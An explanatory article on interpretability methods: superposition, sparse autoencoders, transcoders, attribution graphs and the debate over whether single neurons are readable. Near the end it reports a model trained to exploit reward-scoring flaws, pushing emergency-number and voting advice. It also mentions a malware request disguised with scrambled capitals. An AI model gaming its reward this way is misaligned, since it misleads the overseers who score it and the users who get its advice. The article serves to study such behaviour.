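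When features 1 and 3, which are not neighbours, both equal 1, each gets 1.45 − 1.17 − 0.45 = −0.17, which becomes zero. Feature 2, which lies between them, gets 0.45 + 0.45 − 0.45 = 0.45. The output is therefore zero for both active features and positive for an absent one, an error called interference. If each feature is active 5% of the time, two or more are active together on only about 2% of inputs, so the benefit of storing all five outweighs the interference.

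Each feature has its own direction in h, but each of the two numbers in h responds to several features, as a polysemantic neuron does. Examining the numbers one at a time therefore doesn't isolate the features. Elhage and colleagues thought the geometry almost "too elegant to be true" and warned that it was very unclear what carries over to real networks. The toy model shows that training can produce superposition, but not that superposition explains most polysemantic neurons in a language model.

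### From sparse autoencoders to transcoders

If a model does store rare features in overlapping directions, another network might find those directions by trying to describe each activation vector with only a few of them. A sparse autoencoder takes a vector h from the model and computes

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function f allows no negative values, and each entry of z is the activation of one feature. Each column of W_dec is that feature's direction, so ĥ is a weighted sum of the directions of the active features. A common training loss is

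‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, so a larger λ gives fewer active features but a worse reconstruction. According to Hanna and colleagues, z often has at least 32 times as many entries as h. To find out what a feature represents, researchers run the model on a large body of text and read the passages where the feature is most active. *Towards Monosemanticity*, an October 2023 paper on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer Transformer in this way.

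A sparse autoencoder describes what a vector contains but not how the model computed it. To connect its features before an MLP block with those after it, a researcher has to account for the block's non-linear neurons. A transcoder avoids this by replacing the block with a sparse network trained to imitate its input-output behaviour. It uses the same equations as the autoencoder, but h is the block's input and the target is the block's output. The encoder determines what each feature reads from the residual stream, and the decoder determines what it adds. If an earlier feature adds the vector d and a later one reads along the vector e, the direct connection between them through the stream has weight e · d.

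Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read at one layer but can write to the outputs of that MLP block and all later ones. Its estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over all layers k up to ℓ

where a(k) holds the activations of the features that read at layer k. The training loss adds up the reconstruction errors over all layers, with the penalty

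λ Σ tanh(c · ‖dᵢ‖ · aᵢ)

Here dᵢ contains everything feature i writes. Because tanh levels off at 1, the penalty is close to a count of the active features, and a strongly active feature adds little more to it than a moderately active one.

A cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to many layers, gives shorter explanations than a separate transcoder for each layer. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features that passed the same signal along, which the cross-layer transcoder replaced with features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read but may misdescribe the model. The longer graph also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced one another, and the shorter graph can't show this interaction even if the model relies on it.

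### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of how features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build one in six steps:

1. Replace the model's MLP blocks with the cross-layer transcoder. The result is the replacement model.
2. For the chosen prompt, add a correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP output. Fix the attention patterns and the divisors used in normalisation at the values they had in the original model.
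3. Compute the direct effect of every active feature on every later one and on the logits.
4. Prune the nodes and connections with little influence on the output.
5. Group features that play the same role.
6. Change those features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

After the second step, the replacement reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence for the explanation. Each correction appears in the graph as an error node, which affects later nodes but has no inputs and no interpretation.

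The second step also makes the direct effects linear, because it fixes every non-linear operation between one feature and the next. The effect of feature s on feature t is

a_s · w_{s→t}

where a_s is the activation of s, and w adds up the routes from s to t through the residual stream and the attention heads. A feature's input is then exactly the sum of the connections that lead into it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one earlier feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.4, while another has an activation of 2 and a weight of −0.1. The later feature receives 1.2 − 0.2 = 1.0.

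To decide what to prune, the researchers take the absolute size of each connection and rescale the connections into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the influence of one node on another over paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

If one feature supplies half of a second feature's input, and the second supplies 40% of a logit's input, the first feature's influence on the logit along that path is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the first feature also supplies 10% of the logit's input directly, its total influence is 0.3. Default pruning removes about nine tenths of the nodes and lowers the explained share of the behaviour by about 20%. The pruned graph can still contain hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

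The researchers grouped features because a learned feature is often narrower than the role it plays. When the model turned "The National Digital Analytics Group" into the acronym DAG, three features responded to "digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three as one "supernode". They did the grouping by hand because no automatic clustering method they tried produced all the groupings they needed.

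Testing a group is more complicated than patching a head because the group's features write to many layers. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) change what the features write over a range of layers and recompute only the later layers. Within that range, the direct effects must agree with the graph because nothing else can respond. They therefore regard changes in the model's output as the most important evidence.

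### Dallas, Texas and Austin

Lindsey and colleagues used a transcoder of 30 million features to apply the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised an association between Dallas and Austin, or it might first represent the state.

The graph showed both an indirect route from Dallas to Austin through Texas and a direct connection. In the indirect route, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, while features for "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals. These two groups then activated features that promote "Austin".

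The researchers then inhibited each group of features in the original model by setting their activations to a negative multiple of their usual values. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed those that promote capitals, and the model named the capital of another state. Inhibiting the features that promote capitals made the model give an answer that wasn't a capital.

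For a more specific test, the researchers took the California features from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". When they inhibited the Texas features on the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This answer would not be expected if the model were relying on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

Hanna and colleagues repeated the swap in Gemma-2, an open model with 2 billion parameters. The intervention lowered the probability of "Austin" from 44% to 9% and raised that of "Sacramento" to 30%, making it the most likely answer. They multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value, producing activations that no ordinary prompt would. The swap is therefore good evidence that the model can use a represented state to choose a capital, but weaker evidence of how much its normal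 answer depends on that route and how much on the shortcut.

### Choosing a rhyme before the line begins

Language models output one token at a time, so Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku to choose a rhyming word only when it reached the end of the line. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

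The graph for "rabbit" led back to the line break between the two lines. At that point, before the model wrote the second line, features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". A graph for the earlier word "like" contained the same "rabbit" features, which promoted features for comparisons. This suggested that the planned ending also influenced the words leading up to it.

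When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they also added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green", although the word didn't rhyme. These changes affected the last word only when made at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with that word 70% of the time.

These interventions show that a word represented at the line break can control the rest of the line, but not that the model always works this way. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have planned.

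Later studies of open models found less planning. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), changing rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the rhyme in Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, but there was little sign that those features shaped the words leading up to the rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes to predict the rhyme and compared their accuracy at the line break with their accuracy one position later. The line break's largest advantage grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma-3 model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter model. Because this evidence comes from probes rather than interventions, the paper calls these representations "planning-compatible".

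Models of similar size can also differ in where their rhyme features activate. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 9B for words that rhyme with "night". It activates at the line break after the first line of a couplet but not after the second, when the rhyme is complete. The corresponding feature in Llama 3.1 8B does not activate at line breaks.

### Two routes through an addition

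The researchers could check their feature labels unusually well for addition, because they could plot each feature's activation for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. In the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, two main routes together favoured the answer 95. One combined the approximate sizes of the numbers into a sum near 92, and the other combined the last digits, 6 and 9, to get a last digit of 5.

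Each route depends on "lookup table" features, such as one that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the model needs this step because a feature that adds a separate contribution from each number, and is active when the total is positive, cannot detect "the sum is 5". If it is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both totals are positive. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 contain the same four contributions, so at least one of them must also be positive, which makes the feature active for a wrong sum.

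Suppressing the feature for a last digit of 6 made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the tens digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the feature for a last digit of 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. The intervention separates the last digit from the size of the sum but doesn't allow exact predictions.

These results support a version of the "bag of heuristics" account of arithmetic in which the rules feed into one another. They also partly fit Kantamneni and Tegmark's trigonometric account, since Ameisen and colleagues regard the features they found as more and less precise versions of its calculations. Some important features, such as those for answers that start with 95, don't fit that account. However, a transcoder is trained to describe activations with a few separate features, so it may make a smooth rule look like a list of separate ones.

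The same lookup feature was also active outside arithmetic problems, when the model had to predict the year 1995 in a citation of volume 36 of a journal. Each volume's year is 1959 plus the volume number. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, the model produced a description of carrying the one, a procedure that does not appear in the graph.

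### How much the graphs leave out

Ameisen and colleagues tested their replacement without the corrections. On an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They left out prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so this is a fairly hard test. The reconstruction error was 11.5% for this model's transcoder, which has 10 million features, and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku's, which has 30 million.

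Error nodes represent what the transcoder fails to reconstruct. In one example graph from the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens, and the rest came from error nodes. With separate transcoders for each layer, the tokens' share was 37%. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal.

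A graph can also be wrong about the parts it includes, because the transcoder may reproduce the model's activations by a different mechanism. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. To test the replacement model as a whole, the researchers made the same change to it and to the real model. The effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The case studies are less demanding tests, because in them the researchers usually changed whole groups of features, checked only the direction of the effect, and used the range of layers where the effect was largest.

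Some mechanisms depend on features that stay inactive. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for being unable to answer that are active by default, but familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, the graph would have to include these suppressed features. The researchers found them by comparing that question with one about an invented "Michael Batkin". Without such a comparison, they would have had to search tens of millions of inactive features.

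Each graph also covers only one prompt. In principle, the fixed connections between features could describe the model on all prompts, which was the aim of the original work on circuits. But because millions of features share the residual stream, many pairs have large connections even though they are never active together. For example, many of the strongest connections of a feature that promotes the names of games were to unrelated features. Weighting connections by how often the two features are active together removes most of these unrelated connections, but it also hides cases where one feature works by keeping another inactive.

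Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are the successful ones. Even in those examples, the mechanisms they describe are a small fraction of what the model does. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that understanding one graph took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words.

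### Why the model attends where it does

The largest gap comes from fixing the attention patterns. Like the sum over paths in small models, an attribution graph can't explain why a head attends where it does. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, so an induction head predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" raised the logit for "Sally", but not that the head found it by matching "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues concede that this is a step back from what researchers could explain in two-layer models.

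A multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War caused the same problem. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature on the tokens after that label, but did not show how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

Features can be extended to attention scores, because queries and keys are both sums over features. If the features at the two positions have activations aᵢ and aⱼ and directions dᵢ and dⱼ, then, leaving out errors and normalisation, the score is

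Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ · dᵢᵀ W_QK dⱼ

Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers attention. But with 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 terms for every head and pair of positions. The pattern may also depend on several heads at once.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended attribution graphs to explain where attention heads attend, four months after the original method appeared. Another proposal on the Transformer Circuits Thread, the multitoken transcoder, gives each feature its own attention pattern, which is a mixture of the patterns of the model's heads. This could describe information that several heads move together, but because it uses the heads' existing patterns, it does not by itself explain where they attend.

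Explaining why a model attends to a particular token remains an open problem. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a tool for inspecting how attention heads behave across many texts, but it leaves much of the interpretation to the researcher. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* still describes the field as lacking tools to explain attention to particular tokens. Its method splits the space of queries and keys into a few interpretable parts, and in large language models it has found some that correspond to categories of meaning.

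### Open tools and automatic labels

At first, only Anthropic could trace Claude. Its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library for tracing open models, with a website where users can explore the graphs. According to Hanna and colleagues, the library handles models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with 2 billion for earlier open tools. It saves memory by keeping most of the transcoder on disk until it is needed.

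The 14-billion-parameter models use separate transcoders for each layer, which are easier to train but give longer graphs. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours on an H100 GPU. They estimate about 3,800 hours for one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter model. *CLT-Forge* (2026) provides a library for training cross-layer transcoders at scale.

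Computing a graph is now much easier than interpreting one. Hanna and colleagues describe labelling and grouping features as highly manual, and say nobody knows how to combine the graphs of many prompts into one account of a task. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method to reduce this manual work. The method starts from a finished graph, so it can't recover anything that the transcoder or the frozen attention patterns left out.

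Automatic labels also have the weaknesses of the examples they are based on. Even for addition, Ameisen and colleagues mislabelled features when they had only text passages to go by. They thought the feature for last digits of 6 and 9 represented a sum ending in 5. They found the mistake only by plotting the feature's activity over all pairs of numbers, and few other tasks allow such a plot.

### Are the features the model's own?

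The features in a dictionary depend on its size as well as on the model. Larger dictionaries tend to split one feature into several narrower ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became less general as the transcoder grew. In a related problem called absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general one. For example, a feature for American cities may respond to all of them except New York and Los Angeles, which have their own features.

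Feature splitting weakens any claim that two prompts use different mechanisms, since they may only activate different fragments of the same feature. Researchers can partly fix this by grouping the fragments by hand, but they then have a lot of freedom in choosing the groups. Another proposal is the "Matryoshka" autoencoder, which learns broad and narrow features together. If concepts exist at several levels of generality, there may be no single correct dictionary, and researchers would have to choose the level that suits their question.

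A more basic objection is that interpretable features need not reflect anything the model has learned. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on models with random weights. The resulting features scored about as well as those from trained models on automatic tests of interpretability. This can happen because even random layers preserve information about the input tokens, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to label. So a convincing list of examples that activate a feature is not evidence of a learned computation. The best way to answer the objection is to intervene on the features, as in the California swap, which relies on a relation between states and capitals that a random network has not learned.

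In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features were worse at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts than linear probes on the raw activations, especially for kinds of prompts that were not in the training data. The team then made sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. If a sparse autoencoder discards information that a linear probe can use, it is a poor choice when researchers already know what they are looking for and have labelled examples.

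Lindsey and colleagues accept that simpler tools may be enough to test a known hypothesis. They argue that features are most useful for suggesting hypotheses, and they expect finding hypotheses to become the harder part as models grow more capable. The rhyme study supports their argument, since they had expected the model to improvise its rhymes and the features suggested otherwise. However, they acknowledge that they did not register their predictions in advance.

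They also studied a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the automatic scoring used to train chatbots. One flaw rewarded telling users to call the emergency number, and another rewarded encouraging them to vote. In response to one prompt, 42% of sampled answers told users to call the emergency number and 56% encouraged them to vote. Inhibiting features related to these flaws reduced the figures to 6% and 0%. This is a limited practical success, because the researchers already knew about the flaws and so didn't test whether the method would have uncovered them.

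## Whether single neurons are readable after all

Researchers train sparse autoencoders and transcoders largely because single neurons seemed too hard to interpret. These tools introduce reconstruction errors, and researchers have to choose the size of the dictionary. If neurons are easier to read than they seemed, researchers could often skip this step and study the model's own parts directly. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* made the boldest case that they can.

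The evidence against single neurons being readable includes an InceptionV1 neuron that Olah and colleagues described in 2020 as responding to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked even harder to read. For *Towards Monosemanticity* in 2023, a rater scored the neurons of a one-layer Transformer on a scale up to 14. The median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it.

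OpenAI tried to automate the work in the same year by having one language model explain the neurons of another. GPT-4 read passages with a neuron's activations marked on each token and wrote a short explanation. Then, using only the explanation, it guessed the neuron's activation on each token of a passage. The explanation scored higher the more closely the guesses followed the real activations. The model under study, GPT-2 XL, has 307,200 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. About 1.7% of them, or roughly 5,200, counted as interpretable by the project's most generous measure.

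A low score has several possible causes, though most people took the low scores as a fact about neurons. The neuron may have no simple meaning, or it may have one that GPT-4 missed. The explanation may also be right about when the neuron is active but a poor guide to how strongly it activates.

### Circuits made of neurons

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argued that earlier circuit studies had not compared neurons fairly with learned features. Those studies used the coordinates of the vector that an MLP block adds to the residual stream, and each coordinate mixes thousands of neurons. The paper instead used the activations of the neurons themselves, which have a privileged basis.

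They tested both on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athlete that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "does" to "do". For each of four sentence types, they scored every neuron on 300 sentence pairs that differed in whether the subject was singular or plural, and kept the highest-scoring neurons. On 40 other pairs, they set the remaining neurons to their average activations and measured how much of the logit difference survived. They also ablated the chosen neurons and kept the rest, to check that little of the behaviour was left.

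Circuits of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of output coordinates. When the researchers scored components with integrated gradients, sparse autoencoder features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than neurons did. That gap closed when they switched to relevance patching, which needs one backward pass instead of the ten that their version of integrated gradients needed.

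Relevance patching treats part of each non-linear operation as a constant for the given input, so an activation function x · σ(x) becomes x times a fixed number. It also halves the credit each activation gets wherever the model multiplies two activations. If the factors are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 2 × 3 = 6 and 3 × 2 = 6, a total of 12. Halving both brings the total back to 6, so the attribution scores add up to the same amount at every layer.

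About 200 neurons were then enough for nearly perfect results on both tests, counting a neuron separately at each token position. Results were also good when the researchers chose neurons without using the matched sentences, which matters for behaviours where nobody knows how to write such pairs.

The autoencoders in this comparison had eight times as many features as the model's vectors have dimensions. Better autoencoders might do better, although results for two Gemma 2 models with a different set of autoencoders supported the same conclusions. Subject-verb agreement is also an easy task with rigid templates. But the finding removes one common reason for preferring features to neurons, the belief that a circuit of neurons would have to be far larger.

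A small circuit can still consist of neurons that nobody understands. To see what the neurons represent, Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They excluded 12 neurons by hand and used a program to select 257 others by attribution score. Another team had already described every neuron in this model. For each neuron, they generated 20 candidate descriptions and kept the one that best allowed a simulator to predict the neuron's activations.

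From the 257 neurons, the researchers selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that match those Lindsey and colleagues had found with transcoder features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as neurons for Texas and neurons that promote the names of capitals. Multiplying a group's activations by a factor between −4 and 4 changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for the word "state", and the changes fitted the groups' proposed roles. Suppressing the Texas group, for instance, made the model name the capital of a different state. Across 50 similar questions, changing the strength of one neuron that promotes capitals could switch most of the answers from the capital to the state.

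Choosing 23 of 257 neurons by their descriptions makes it easy to see the pattern one hopes for. One neuron in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the Austin group responds to words ending in "un". The interventions are better evidence than the labels, although the researchers also chose a separate factor for each group.

### Rereading the cat-and-car neuron

Cammarata is disputing evidence that he helped to produce. He was an author of the 2020 essay on InceptionV1 and started OpenAI's project on automated explanations. He also has an interest in the outcome, because he works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability and was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He calls his essay informal and presents it as a working hypothesis.

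When he looked again at the images that activate the cat-and-car neuron, he decided that it detects a V-shape, which a cat's pointed face and the front of a car share. IBTimes UK reports that fox faces and V-shaped flames also activate the neuron, while rounded shapes lower its activation. According to Hindustan Times, pool tables activate it too, but a dobermann's face does not. Cat legs, which were also on the original list, fit the V-shape description less obviously. thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, a commentary on the essay, quotes Cammarata's claim that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred such neurons, each for a pose that cars, dogs and other objects share.

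Cammarata's objection to the original superposition circuit is more serious. In that circuit, a car signal seemed to spread over dog neurons for later layers to recover, but he reports that no later neuron reads the combination. He adds that he never saw another circuit of this kind and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published another. Anyone with a copy of the network can check from its weights whether a later neuron reads the signal, whereas there is no such check on whether "V-shape" is a good name for something.

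He proposes that most mixed neurons result from "recursive generalization" rather than superposition. A neuron starts with one concept, then adds offshoots of it, then offshoots of those. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" later detected "diy", and later still "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call it polysemantic.

If the network grouped a neuron's concepts only because they seldom occur together, knowing one of them reveals almost nothing about the others. If the neuron grew by generalization, the other concepts should be close in meaning, and patient study should reveal the connection. Another of Cammarata's examples, which thezvi quotes, is a neuron in a large language model that responded mostly to "pr", but also to seemingly random strings from web addresses and to some Bengali. When he decoded the strings and translated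 the Bengali, both turned out to involve "pr" as well.

Such examples can mislead, because a long enough chain of small steps can connect almost any two ideas. Cammarata's case is stronger because he follows neurons through training, where he can see whether the offshoots appeared one after another. He did this with the least legible neurons he could find in a newly trained copy of the original InceptionV1, and reports that they were expanding to related concepts.

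In the original network, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He attributes this to architectural problems that made the late layers overflow, and to weak tools that made the result look worse. He also trained a version with more recent architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and found 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes and judged all of them broadly legible. The smaller ones had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for particular kinds.

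This last observation is the most informative because, if networks combine unrelated concepts when they run out of neurons, the smallest versions should have been the hardest to interpret. But Cammarata alone judged what was "easily interpretable". The retrained network is also a different network, so we can't use its neurons to determine what the original ones represent. And toy models still show that superposition can occur when features are rare enough. The dispute is over how much occurs in networks people use.

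### What 1.7% and 90% count

Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron that can be strongly positive on some tokens and strongly negative on others has two poles. This possibility comes from the design of recent models. In GPT-2, a neuron's activation hardly goes below zero. Most newer models use a gated design called SwiGLU, in which each neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, the gate g and a second sum u, and multiplies them:

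activation = SiLU(g) · u, with SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e⁻ᵍ)

SiLU leaves a large positive number almost unchanged and turns a negative one into a small negative number. With a size of 2 for g and 3 for u, the four combinations of signs give:

| g | u | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5.28 |
| 2 | −3 | −5.28 |
| −2 | 3 | −0.72 |
| −2 | −3 | 0.72 |

So the positive pole includes two cases, one in which both sums are positive and one in which both are negative. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) introduced a tool that treats the four sign combinations separately, because in some neurons they have quite different functions. Sorting activations only by their final sign can miss these differences.

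Counting poles also makes the result look better than counting neurons would. If each pole had a 90% chance of having one main job, independently of the other, only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and those two jobs could still be different.

The 1.7% from 2023 is the share of neurons whose activations an automatic explanation predicted well, while the 90% is an estimate of how many poles have one main job. These measures can disagree, because a neuron with a single job can fail the prediction test if the explanation is vague about how strongly it activates, and one with two unrelated jobs can pass if the explanation lists both. The model, the tools and the unit of counting also changed, and thezvi likewise warns against reading the two figures as a jump from 1.7% to 90%.

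Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata, working with modern AI tools, now judges about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons to have one main meaning, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. The model has not changed since 2023, so the whole difference between 1.7% and 70% must come from better tools and a different standard. Nobody has separated their effects, for example by running the old test with new explanations.

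Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with one job depends on how weak an activation researchers count as a response. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting only strong activations, he estimates that about 97% of the neurons in the small sets he has examined more closely are not arbitrary mixtures. He would rather not reduce the question to a single score, but he included one because early readers wanted a rough number.

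Some neurons' apparent second functions were artifacts of the tools. Part of the Titanic neuron's activity looked unrelated to the ship until he noticed that it was often predicting "boat" as the next word. The tool missed this because it evaluated each activation using only the preceding text.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks Cammarata's definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose, and that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic. His objection seems right about the 90% figure, which includes offshoots that another rater might count as separate meanings. It is weaker against the claim that the groupings are rarely arbitrary, since someone could call the Titanic neuron polysemantic and still agree that steam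 engines aren't a random addition.

To settle that, raters would need to judge whether groups of meanings belong together without knowing which groups come from a single neuron and which were drawn at random from different neurons. If they called most of the random groups "related" too, the same rating for a single neuron's meanings would be very weak evidence that they belong together.

### Testing neurons in a larger study

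In November 2026 Goodfire published a more technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP block in such a model consists of many smaller blocks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token.

They set out three ways neurons could have turned out to be useless as units. Single neurons might rarely matter on their own, they might respond to too wide a range of inputs for any short description, or the descriptions might be too imprecise to predict anything.

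To see how many activations the model needs, the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations in each forward pass. This raised the loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence on later components came from its extreme activations, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. A description of only the strong activations therefore covers most of what the neuron does, which gives some support to Cammarata's practice of focusing on them.

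Some weak activations matter, however. Tigges and colleagues had to treat double negatives, where the gate and the second sum are both below zero, separately, and used them to restore the model's reasoning. These activations tend to be small, as in the table above, so a rule that keeps only the largest will discard many of them.

**Subcircuits and modes.** Researchers usually label a neuron by collecting the texts that activate it most and looking for a common theme. Tigges and colleagues treated this as secondary to what the neuron does in the model's computation. For each of the neuron's important activations, they traced which earlier neurons had driven it and which later neurons used its output. Each trace gave a subcircuit, and they grouped similar subcircuits into "modes". Because modes depend on the part the neuron plays, they can group passages with little in common and separate passages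 that contain the same word.

Most of the neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The rest had only a few important modes. One neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

This is a better definition of a neuron's job than a common theme, because it depends less on the reader's imagination. But part of the difficulty remains, because a program that groups subcircuits needs a measure of how similar two of them are. With a looser measure, the program will find fewer modes.

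A neuron with one clear mode would not show that neurons are special, because random directions in activation space might have one too. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2013 study of vision models by Szegedy and colleagues, in which single neurons seemed no more interpretable than random combinations of neurons. The proper control is therefore to put random directions through the same procedure. Tigges and colleagues include such baselines, but their headline results cover only neurons, so those results don't show how much better neurons are than random directions.

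The researchers had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, then tested the descriptions in several ways. A judge model given only a neuron's description could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy.

Random text makes this test fairly easy. A vague description such as "American states" would separate passages about Colorado from most random passages. The accuracy would also mean less in ordinary use, where most neurons are rarely active. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, whether or not the neuron fires. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would pick out 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires, but also 4,995 in which it doesn't, so fewer than 2% of the judge's positive answers would be right.

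The simulation test is more demanding. Ablating a neuron damages the model's predictions. The researchers replaced the neuron's activations with values that a model had predicted, token by token, from the neuron's description, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. Unlike the 2023 correlation score, this test gives more weight to activations that the model depends on. Even in the range of high activations, where descriptions work best, the predicted values repaired only 73% of the damage that could be repaired.

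Finally, the agents used the descriptions to write new texts, some of which activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is evidence that a description captures something the neuron responds to. It doesn't rule out that the neuron also responds to something else, because a text can maximally activate a neuron by matching just one of the things it responds to.

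All three tests of descriptions concern when and how strongly a neuron fires. A neuron's effect on the model also depends on the vector it adds to the residual stream and on which later components read that vector. The subcircuit analysis covers this, so it is the more important half of the paper for anyone who wants to explain a computation.

### More neurons in larger models

The sparsity results all come from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measures how many neurons each model has to keep on each token for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. The post, published on 28 November 2026, was the group's first on the forum LessWrong, and nobody has reviewed it.

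In all four families of dense models, whose MLP blocks have no experts, the share of neurons that were necessary fell as the models grew. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number of necessary neurons still rose steeply.

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
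| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

A person spending one second on each neuron would need more than three days to look through the 286,000 neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model uses for a single token.

Part of the increase may come from setting the limit as a percentage of each model's loss. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so a 2.9% limit is stricter for them. A loss of 3 could rise by 0.087, while a loss of 2 could rise by only 0.058. This seems unlikely to explain a 20-fold increase, but it makes the exact ratios less meaningful.

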